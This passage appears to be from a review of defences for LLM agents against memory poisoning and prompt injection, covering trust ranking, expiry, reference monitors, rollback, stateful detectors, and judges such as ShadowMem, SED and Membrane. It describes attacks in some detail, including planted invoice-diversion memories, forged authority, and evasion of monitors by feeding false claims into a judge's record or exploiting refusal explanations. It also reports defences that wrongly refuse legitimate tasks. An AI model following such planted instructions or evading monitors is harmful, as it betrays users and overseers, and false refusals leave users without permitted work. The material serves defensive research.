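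Trust-weighted ranking multiplies an entry's relevance by a trust score for its source. If the stranger's entry has a relevance of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.2, it scores 0.18. An entry from the user with a relevance of 0.5 and a trust score of 1 scores 0.5 and ranks higher. But the system may still return the stranger's entry if it fetches the top 20 memories, or if nothing else in the store mentions invoices. Gao and colleagues found that ranking by source hardly reduced direct attacks, though it worked well against split ones. A stricter system could exclude everything below a minimum trust score, but it would lose true information from new contacts.

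An *expiry date* deletes an entry after a fixed time. It works best against delayed triggers. If memories last 90 days, a false address for the auditor planted in February is gone before the year-end accounts. Expiry does much less against an entry that the agent uses often. The ten-session calculation used invented rates of 95% for a write and 35% for harm in each relevant session. At those rates, the attack still has a 78% chance of causing at least one leak if the entry expires after four relevant sessions.

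Genuine preferences expire too, so users have to repeat themselves. Extending an entry's expiry date whenever the agent uses it would fix that, but it would also preserve any planted memory the agent keeps using. When the agent writes a new record based on an old entry, the new record needs to inherit the old date, or each copy will restart the expiry period for planted content.

### Telling the model which source to believe

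A developer can leave a doubtful entry in the context window and tell the model how to weigh it. Jain and colleagues tested a short paragraph of such instructions in Security Arena. It tells the defender to distrust later additions and supposed third-party certificates, and to trust the earlier, main part of the input if they conflict with it.

Claude Opus 4.6 attacked three models in six scenarios and could revise its text after each reply, as in the main experiment. It won 110 of 270 battles without the paragraph and 70 of 270 with it, so the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Each cell below gives wins out of 45 battles.

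| What the attacker wants | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance of a rejected paper, using forged scores | 13 | 0 |
| Free goods, using false authority | 10 | 0 |
| A good security score for a risky vendor | 6 | 1 |
| A forbidden account number in meeting tasks | 30 | 23 |
| Approval of faulty code | 33 | 28 |
| A previous user's password | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph stopped both attacks that relied on invented authority. It made no difference in the password scenario, which isn't surprising because the attacker there doesn't contradict an earlier statement. The smaller changes in the other three scenarios could be due to chance.

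Without the paragraph, attacks that invoked an invented authority succeeded 23 times, all against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other two models had no such failures to prevent, so this result shows that the paragraph fixed a weakness in one model. In a test of ordinary requests, the judge rated 22 of 30 answers helpful without the paragraph and 23 of 30 with it. This is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest loss of helpfulness.

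The defenders in Security Arena had no long-term memory. For agents that have it, trusting the earlier statement would be a risky general rule. Addresses, deadlines and prices change, and an agent that always believes the older entry will keep using outdated ones. If the stranger's claim reaches memory first, the agent would keep believing it even after the user corrects it. Preferring the more trustworthy source would be safer, but that requires a record of where each entry came from.

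### Estimating which memory causes an action

Source labels can't flag a harmful entry that came from a trusted colleague. *DriftGuard* presents a defence that instead estimates how each retrieved memory would affect the current task. The direct way to do this is to rerun the task without that memory, or without its suspicious part. With four memories, that means four extra runs before every action.

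DriftGuard does these replays in advance to train a smaller model:

1. It pauses a practice agent just before an action and saves its state.
2. An LLM rewrites one retrieved memory to remove any suspected harmful instruction, keeping the rest.
3. The agent finishes the task once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
4. The program records whether the rewrite changed the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task. It repeats the comparison three times and takes the majority result.

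The trained model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, takes the request, the memories and the work so far as input and predicts the probability of each of those four effects. In live use, if any of the four probabilities passes a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent acts.

The table compares DriftGuard with three other defences. The success rates are for the sleeper attack by Pulipaka and colleagues on the Mem2ActBench benchmark. The extra time and tokens are averages per task from a separate set of 100 tasks.

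| Defence | Attack success (%) | Task success (%) | Extra seconds | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4 | 11.5 | 0 | 0 |
| SMSR | 52.7 | 24.3 | 17.2 | 1,842 |
| LLM that inspects memories | 13.9 | 39.5 | 8.5 | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 11.7 | 42.7 | 6.2 | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 3.3 | 56.1 | 1.5 | 986 |

Replaying the task for each memory took roughly 20 times as long as DriftGuard, or about half a minute per task if the same ratio holds for the 1.5 seconds in the table. Rewriting memories takes up about 80% of DriftGuard's own delay. DriftGuard still needs replays for its training data, where each action requires 12 runs with a rewritten memory (four memories, three repetitions each) besides the original runs. A developer does these runs once instead of during every task, but would probably need new ones if the agent's work changed much.

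DriftGuard predicts which memories are harmful less precisely than the low attack rates suggest. On MPBench with a GPT-5.6 Luna agent, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. When DriftGuard's threshold allowed it to flag 10% of harmless memories, it caught 55% of the harmful ones, so only about one in five flagged memories was harmful. DriftGuard can tolerate these false alarms because it rewrites flagged memories and tries to keep their useful content. But when the threshold was so low that it rewrote nearly everything, task success collapsed.

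*DriftGuard* acknowledges that its method, which trains on one memory at a time, doesn't capture interactions between memories. The method may therefore label both copies of a duplicated instruction as harmless, and the agent-side loop could make this problem worse. *DriftGuard* tested its defence against existing types of attack, not text designed to beat its risk model, and offers no guarantee against new types.

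### Permissions outside the model

All the defences so far depend on a language model's judgement at some point. An alternative is to assume that the attacker has already deceived the model, and restrict what the model can do. A *reference monitor* is a program that checks every tool call against fixed rules before the call takes effect. The monitor doesn't interpret the planted memory, so it works the same however persuasive that memory is. If the rules forbid the invoice assistant from emailing addresses outside the client list, the monitor blocks any email to the stranger.

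*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems. Progent checks each tool call and its details against a list of permissions, and can be added to an existing agent. Its developers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL goes further by labelling each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, then checking the labels before the data reaches a tool. It requires rebuilding the agent and uses nearly three times as many tokens. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

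Those figures come from fixed attacks, and many filters had looked strong against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore retested Progent on AgentDojo, with an agent running the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack by hand to target Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

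An informed attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so the lower figure mainly shows that this particular text was no improvement. It isn't evidence that knowing about Progent doesn't help an attacker. The researchers used a single template and no automated search, and a more capable agent might have carried out complex attacks that the small model couldn't. They call the result consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors, but not proof of it.

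False memories could also affect Progent's rules, because an LLM writes them. If that LLM's input includes the false invoice preference when it writes the rules, it may add the stranger's address to the permitted recipients. The rules are safer when they come from the user's request and settings that the agent can't edit.

Systems that track the sources of information typically don't let untrusted information authorise important actions. If such a system trusts everything in memory, a stranger's claim becomes trusted as soon as the agent saves it, but if it trusts nothing there, the user's real preferences can't guide important actions either. Each entry therefore needs a source label that stays with it through every summary and rewrite, and the system has to treat entries without a label as untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of one such system, FIDES, treats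 them as trusted.

### When the harmful choice is a permitted one

A permission can be too broad to help. In the GhostWriter scenario where a colleague's new address is false, a rule that lets the assistant send email allows the misdirected message. Limiting recipients to the company directory would block it, as long as the assistant can't update the directory from its own memory, but someone then has to add every new contact by hand.

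Such a rule works because it checks the address against a source that the attacker can't change. The program can check the invoice attack in a similar way, by comparing the recipients with the client's record. Many harmful choices can't be checked against a record. If a planted memory makes a purchasing assistant favour one of two approved suppliers, a rule about permitted suppliers allows either order and can't determine which one the user would have preferred. A spending limit or a second approval for large orders would reduce the loss without detecting the attack.

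Source tracking helps only partly here. An address can keep its label when the agent copies it from memory into an email. But if a false claim about quality leads the agent to choose one supplier over another, the order may contain nothing from the planted entry. Security engineers call this an *implicit flow*, and Narisetty and colleagues describe it as a long-standing problem for systems that label data. The system could treat every decision made with the entry in the context window as untrusted, but it would then interrupt the user far more often.

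A monitor also can't make an agent act, so it doesn't help when a poisoned lesson leads the assistant to refuse legitimate requests. It also doesn't help when the assistant gives the user a wrong answer without calling a tool. In both cases, the firm still has to keep the false entry out of memory or find it later.

### Undoing the damage

Deleting a planted memory may not be enough, because the agent may have written newer copies of it, as happened in all five MemoryDojo systems.

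The simplest complete repair is a *rollback*, which restores a copy of the memory from before the attack. If the hostile text arrived in session $t_0$, the operator restores $M_{t_0-1}$ and loses every genuine memory since then. The loss is small after a day but large after ten months. An attacker who knows that the firm keeps copies for 30 days can also delay the trigger for longer than that, so that every remaining copy contains the planted entry by the time it takes effect.

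A selective rollback tries to keep the genuine memories. This requires the system to record which retrieved entries and tool results were in the context window when it wrote each new entry. The operator can then remove the planted entry, every entry written while it was in the context window, and every entry written while any of those were in the context window.

This can remove nearly as much as a full rollback. Suppose an assistant writes five entries in each of the ten sessions after the attack. At the retrieval rates measured in MemoryDojo for simple attack texts, the planted content would have been present when the assistant wrote about 45 of the 50 entries in A-MEM and 17 in Graphiti, not counting indirect copies. Most of those entries would be harmless. Instead of deleting them, an operator could quarantine them and restore the ones that someone checks and finds harmless, or rebuild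 them from the saved session records with the hostile text removed. Rebuilding takes at least one model call per session. The operator would also need to correct the records of sessions in which the assistant forwarded an invoice, or the update will write the habit back into memory.

Finding the entry to start from is a separate problem. MemAudit, as *DriftGuard* describes it, looks for that entry after someone has observed harmful behaviour. It estimates how much each memory influenced the behaviour and checks for memories that don't fit with the rest. Because this doesn't hold up a live task, an investigator has time for the slow replays that DriftGuard was designed to avoid.

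The operator also has to deal with whatever is outside the memory, including the stranger's email in the inbox, changed settings, shared documents and learned skills. A rollback can't retrieve invoices the assistant has already sent.

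## Can defenders use their own record of past attacks?

Attackers usually leave traces before they do any damage, because most of their attempts fail. Suppose the invoice assistant receives five emails in a week from five senders, each giving a different reason to copy invoices to the same address. Any one of them could come from a real bookkeeper, but the five together are almost certainly an attack. An assistant that judges each email separately and then forgets it can't notice the pattern, while the attacker remembers every attempt. A defender who also keeps a record could reduce that advantage.

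### A defender that remembers earlier rounds

In most of Security Arena's battles, only the attacker remembers earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues also ran 216 battles in which they varied whether the defender kept the earlier rounds in its context window and whether the attacker's instructions told it to expect a defender that did. Claude Opus attacked three models in three scenarios. The table shows how many battles it won.

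| The attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts fresh | Defender remembers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defender that starts fresh | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| A defender that remembers | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

In the top row, only the defender's memory changes. The attacker's wins fell by nearly half, and a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 90 experiments.

The drop from 31 attacker wins to 8 can't be credited to the defender's memory, because the attacker's instructions also changed. The new instructions alone cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 2 against a defender with no memory. With those instructions, the attacker won more often when the defender had memory (8 wins) than when it didn't (2 wins), though the difference could be due to chance. A real attacker would use whichever instructions worked better, so 17 of 54 (31.5%) is the better estimate of the risk to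 a defender with memory.

Nearly all of the benefit came from one scenario, in which the defender lists tasks from a meeting transcript and must not include a certain account number. Memory cut the attacker's wins in that scenario from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the rejected paper scenario. A defender that sees a fifth version of the same meeting has good reason to suspect that the transcripts are made up, whereas a series of coding questions looks like ordinary work. Claude Opus, as the defender, revealed the password in all six battles without memory and in all six with it.

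### Detectors for image classifiers

Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already tried this idea on image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They studied attackers who change a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. An attacker who can see only the label has to find the right change by trial and error, usually by sending a long series of nearly identical pictures, which looks suspicious even when no single picture does.

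Their detector keeps each account's recent pictures for a limited time. A neural network $E$ turns every picture into a short list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar numbers. For a new picture $q$, the detector finds the $k$ most similar earlier ones and calculates their average distance from it:

$$D(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(q)-E(q_i)\rVert$$

If $D(q)$ is below a threshold, the service treats the picture as part of an attack and cancels the account. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. A single false alarm is enough to cancel an account, and if false alarms were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

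The paper measures security by how many times the detector caught the attacker before an attack succeeded, since the attacker loses an account with each detection. It also tests the detector against *query blinding*, in which the attacker disguises each picture but can still learn what they need from the label, and the detector remained effective.

The 2019 detector didn't hold up against later attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced OARS, a way of modifying existing attacks to avoid such detectors, and tested it on four detectors, including the 2019 one. The attack success rate had been close to zero against the best detector, but the strongest modified attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that adaptive attacks can adjust the size and direction of each change so that no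 two pictures are similar enough to raise an alarm. It adds that comparing pairs of pictures also causes false alarms, because honest users sometimes send similar ones.

More recent detectors look for other patterns. The one in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also tracks how the classifier's confidence scores change over a series of queries. The paper reports a false positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for other leading detectors. Even 6% would be far too high for a service that cancels accounts automatically.

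### From pictures to emails

The main lesson for agents is that a detector's success against attackers who ignore it is weak evidence that it will stop attackers who know how it works. Nasr and colleagues found the same with defences that keep no history.

Text also gives an attacker more freedom than pictures do. An altered picture has to stay close to the original, so the attacker's attempts resemble one another, but a hostile email can use any wording, sender or pretext. Legitimate office mail is repetitive. A supplier may send nearly the same message every month, so a detector that looks for similar text could flag the supplier and miss the attacker. The detector would also have few attempts to compare, since Security Arena's attackers often succeeded within 15 attempts.

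Defenders can sometimes link attempts by their goal. An email that tries to divert invoices has to include the address where they should go, and a program can compare that address with those in earlier attempts without judging the wording. The attacker can avoid a match by setting up a new address for each attempt, but this takes some effort. If the goal is to make the agent prefer one supplier, there may be no address to compare, but the program could compare the supplier's name instead.

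### A separate record for a judge

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, which keeps a security record of a task separate from the agent's own memory. The name comes from the *shadow stack*, a protected copy of the addresses a program returns to after each subroutine. If an attacker changes the original addresses, the computer can detect the change by comparing them with the copy.

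ShadowMem has two roles, both played by the small model Qwen3-4B. At each step, a *memory manager* updates the record, and a *judge* uses it to approve or block the agent's next action:

$$m_t = \text{manager}(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = \text{judge}(a_t, m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the record at step $t$, $s_{t-1}$ is what happened in the previous step, $a_t$ is the proposed action and $d_t$ is the decision. The judge doesn't have to reread the whole history, which saves tokens. In one attack, a user asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to him. The record shows first that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge approves the first two steps and blocks the email.

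Wang and colleagues train both roles with reinforcement learning. The judge gets a reward for each correct decision. The manager gets a reward for the current decision and smaller rewards for later decisions, so it learns to keep details that matter only later.

The first test uses attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking tool calls, the method that worked best against every model in AgentLAB. Without a defence, all of these attacks succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues then had the attacker adapt to ShadowMem by planting false claims in its record, ordering the judge to approve everything, or doing both. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and the last column gives the share of legitimate tasks completed.

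| Version | Ordinary attack | Aimed at the record | Aimed at the judge | Aimed at both | Legitimate tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShadowMem, untrained | 0.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Trained judge without a record | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 77.8 |
| ShadowMem, trained | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 94.4 |

The untrained version stopped every ordinary attack only because it stopped every task, including the legitimate ones. The adaptive attacker then persuaded it to approve harmful actions. In one case, the attacker claimed that the security team had approved sharing a document, and the manager recorded this as fact. After training, the manager recorded the same claim as unverified and suspicious.

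The improvement is large, but the test was small. Every attack success rate in the table is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests 24 test attacks, although the paper's description of its data implies 41. If there were 24, the trained version failed twice against the ordinary attack and three times against the combined one. Two failures in 24 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

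In a second test, the attacker hid new instructions in tool results as the task went on. These attacks succeeded 93–98% of the time against three undefended models and never against the same models with ShadowMem. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. However, the training data included the same kinds of attack in the same two AgentDojo environments, so the result doesn't show how well ShadowMem handles unfamiliar attacks.

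The record starts empty with each task, and Wang and colleagues leave memory poisoning out of scope. ShadowMem might stop a stranger who manipulates the invoice assistant during one long task, but it wouldn't connect five emails that the assistant handles in separate sessions.

### What SED learns from successful attacks

SED carries lessons over from one task to the next. Le and colleagues tested it with two automated attackers that query the protected agent and revise their text after each reply. The attackers try to get answers to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table compares attack success rates, in percent, for SED and the best of four other defences in each row.

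| Model | Attacker | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

SED did best in every row, but it led by a wide margin mainly on DeepSeek, the most vulnerable model. On Kimi K3, it did only slightly better than SafeHarbor, a defence that retrieves safety rules written in advance.

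Two further tests suggest that the stored lessons account for much of the defence's benefit. On DeepSeek, simply showing the agent records of past successful attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98.0% to 42.3%. Turning the records into rules lowered it to 28.1%, and organising the rules into a tree lowered it to 17.8%. In a separate run of X-Teaming against GLM-5.2, the success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept learning, so most of the benefit came from the early lessons.

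SED also made successful attacks take more attempts. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo got answers to 98 without a defence, typically on the third attempt. With SED, it got answers to 10, typically after 11 or 12 attempts.

But SED learns nothing from attacks that the agent resists. The stranger's first four emails could fail without adding anything to SED's library, and the firm would have to lose an invoice before SED wrote a rule. An operator can reduce this problem by starting with rules learned from attacks elsewhere.

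### What Membrane learns, and what poisoning does to it

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks requests before they reach the model or agent. Each entry in Membrane's memory lists conditions for blocking a request, along with similar requests that the system should allow. The system looks up entries more by the attacker's strategy than by subject, so a lesson about one harmful topic can apply to another.

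On HarmBench, six jailbreak methods had success rates of 0.0% to 22.3% against Membrane, which refused 2.9–6.1% of legitimate requests. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, Membrane did much worse against some methods, with attack success rates from 0.9% to 53.2%, and it refused 7.4–14.0% of legitimate tasks. Some other defences let fewer of these attacks through, but they refused more than half of the legitimate tasks.

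Choi and colleagues also tested whether Membrane could learn to stop an attack method that was missing from its starting memory. One such method persuades the model with plausible arguments. Its success rate on AgentHarm fell from 73.9% to 34.5% as Membrane gained experience, while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. False refusals rose in 11 of the 12 such tests.

These attacks are weaker evidence than the adaptive attacks on SED because the attackers had prepared their texts against a model without Membrane and didn't revise them after Membrane refused them. The researchers also supplied a matching harmless request for each attack, which Membrane would have to find or write itself in real use.

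Attackers can also target a defender's memory of past attacks. Choi and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the feedback that Membrane learns from. In one experiment, the attacker tried to get harmful requests recorded as safe, and 20% poisoning raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%. In another, the attacker tried to get safe requests recorded as harmful, and false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. The larger effect was on legitimate work, as it was when Noor and Jiang poisoned SED.

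The rise of 4.6 percentage points is an average. The rise could be much larger for requests close to the poisoned entries, which Membrane retrieved in at most 7.5% of cases. Noor and Jiang instead scored requests covered by their poisoned rule separately from unrelated tasks, so the two results don't show which system is easier to poison.

An attacker who could write directly to Membrane's memory raised its false refusal rate to 32.1%. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight brought the rate back to 10.8%, because Membrane no longer retrieved them. But correct lessons from new attacks also start out unchecked, so with this protection Membrane can learn only as fast as someone reviews its entries.

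### New accounts and private copies

A record of one account's behaviour is useful only if new accounts are hard to get. If an attack needs 60 attempts and the defender blocks each account after five, the attacker needs 12 accounts. Chen and colleagues assume that each account requires something like a payment card or a phone number. But an email address is usually free, and the stranger doesn't need an account with the invoice firm.

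The defender can instead compare attempts from all senders, but honest people also send similar messages, so including more senders produces more accidental matches. An attacker can also use a strict detector to harm someone else. For example, the attacker might get a competitor's real emails blocked by sending obvious attacks that resemble the competitor's invoices.

A defender's record can't help against attempts the defender never sees. Chen and colleagues note that their method can't detect attackers who prepare a picture on a substitute model and send only the finished version. They suggest combining their method with a defence designed for such attacks.

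The more closely an attacker's private copy matches the target, the fewer attempts the defender is likely to see. In Security Arena's replay test, attack sequences succeeded 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 11.8% of the time against other models. If sequences succeeded independently at those rates, an attacker with an exact copy would need an average of about 1.5 sequences to succeed against the real target, while one who had practised on a different model would need about 8.5. Attackers who practise on a poor copy may therefore still make enough attempts on the target for the defender to find a pattern.

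### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To connect February's email with one in November, a defender has to keep information about both. Chen and colleagues warn that storing users' queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector stores a short numerical code for each picture instead of the picture. A firm could similarly store embeddings instead of emails, but embeddings are useful for comparison because they still reflect what the emails are about.

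Deleting records after 30 days would limit the harm from a leak, but an attacker could wait 31 days between attempts, so that no record of the last one remained. Defenders could instead keep only the addresses that emails give for sending invoices. A leak would then reveal less, and defenders could keep the records longer, but they would miss attacks with other goals.

A company that provides assistants to thousands of firms could notice the same hostile email arriving at many of them, which no single firm could do. But it would have to compare private mail across customers, and some customers may have promised their own clients that nobody else would read that mail.

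An agent that loads old emails to help it recognise attacks could also leak those emails, just as defenders in Security Arena leaked the previous user's password. Using a separate judge, as ShadowMem does, reduces that risk, provided the judge's explanations don't repeat private details to the attacker.

### Refusals that inform the attacker

When a defender blocks an attempt, the attacker learns that the attempt failed and sometimes why. Chen and colleagues suggest waiting for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query led to the ban. The delay does little harm when the service only labels pictures. But an agent that keeps working for a suspected attacker might send an invoice during the delay, so it would have to block risky actions at once, and the attacker may notice.

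Wang and colleagues measured how much ShadowMem's explanations help an attacker. The original attack program succeeded 12.5% of the time whether or not it could read the judge's explanations. A stronger attacker, OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5, succeeded 16.7% of the time when it read the explanations and 25.0% when it also read the security record.

In one of these successes, the attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential strategy document. The record of an earlier failure listed the confidentiality label and the colleagues who shared the file. In its next request, the attacker accounted for both by claiming that the file was an outdated copy and that the colleagues had moved to the approved version. Nothing in the task contradicted this story, so ShadowMem accepted it.

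The invoice assistant can avoid much of this problem because its user and its attacker are different people. It can tell the user why it ignored an email and send no reply to the sender. When the attacker is the user, the assistant can't explain a refusal without informing the attacker. If it gives vague refusals instead, honest users won't know how to correct a request it has misunderstood.
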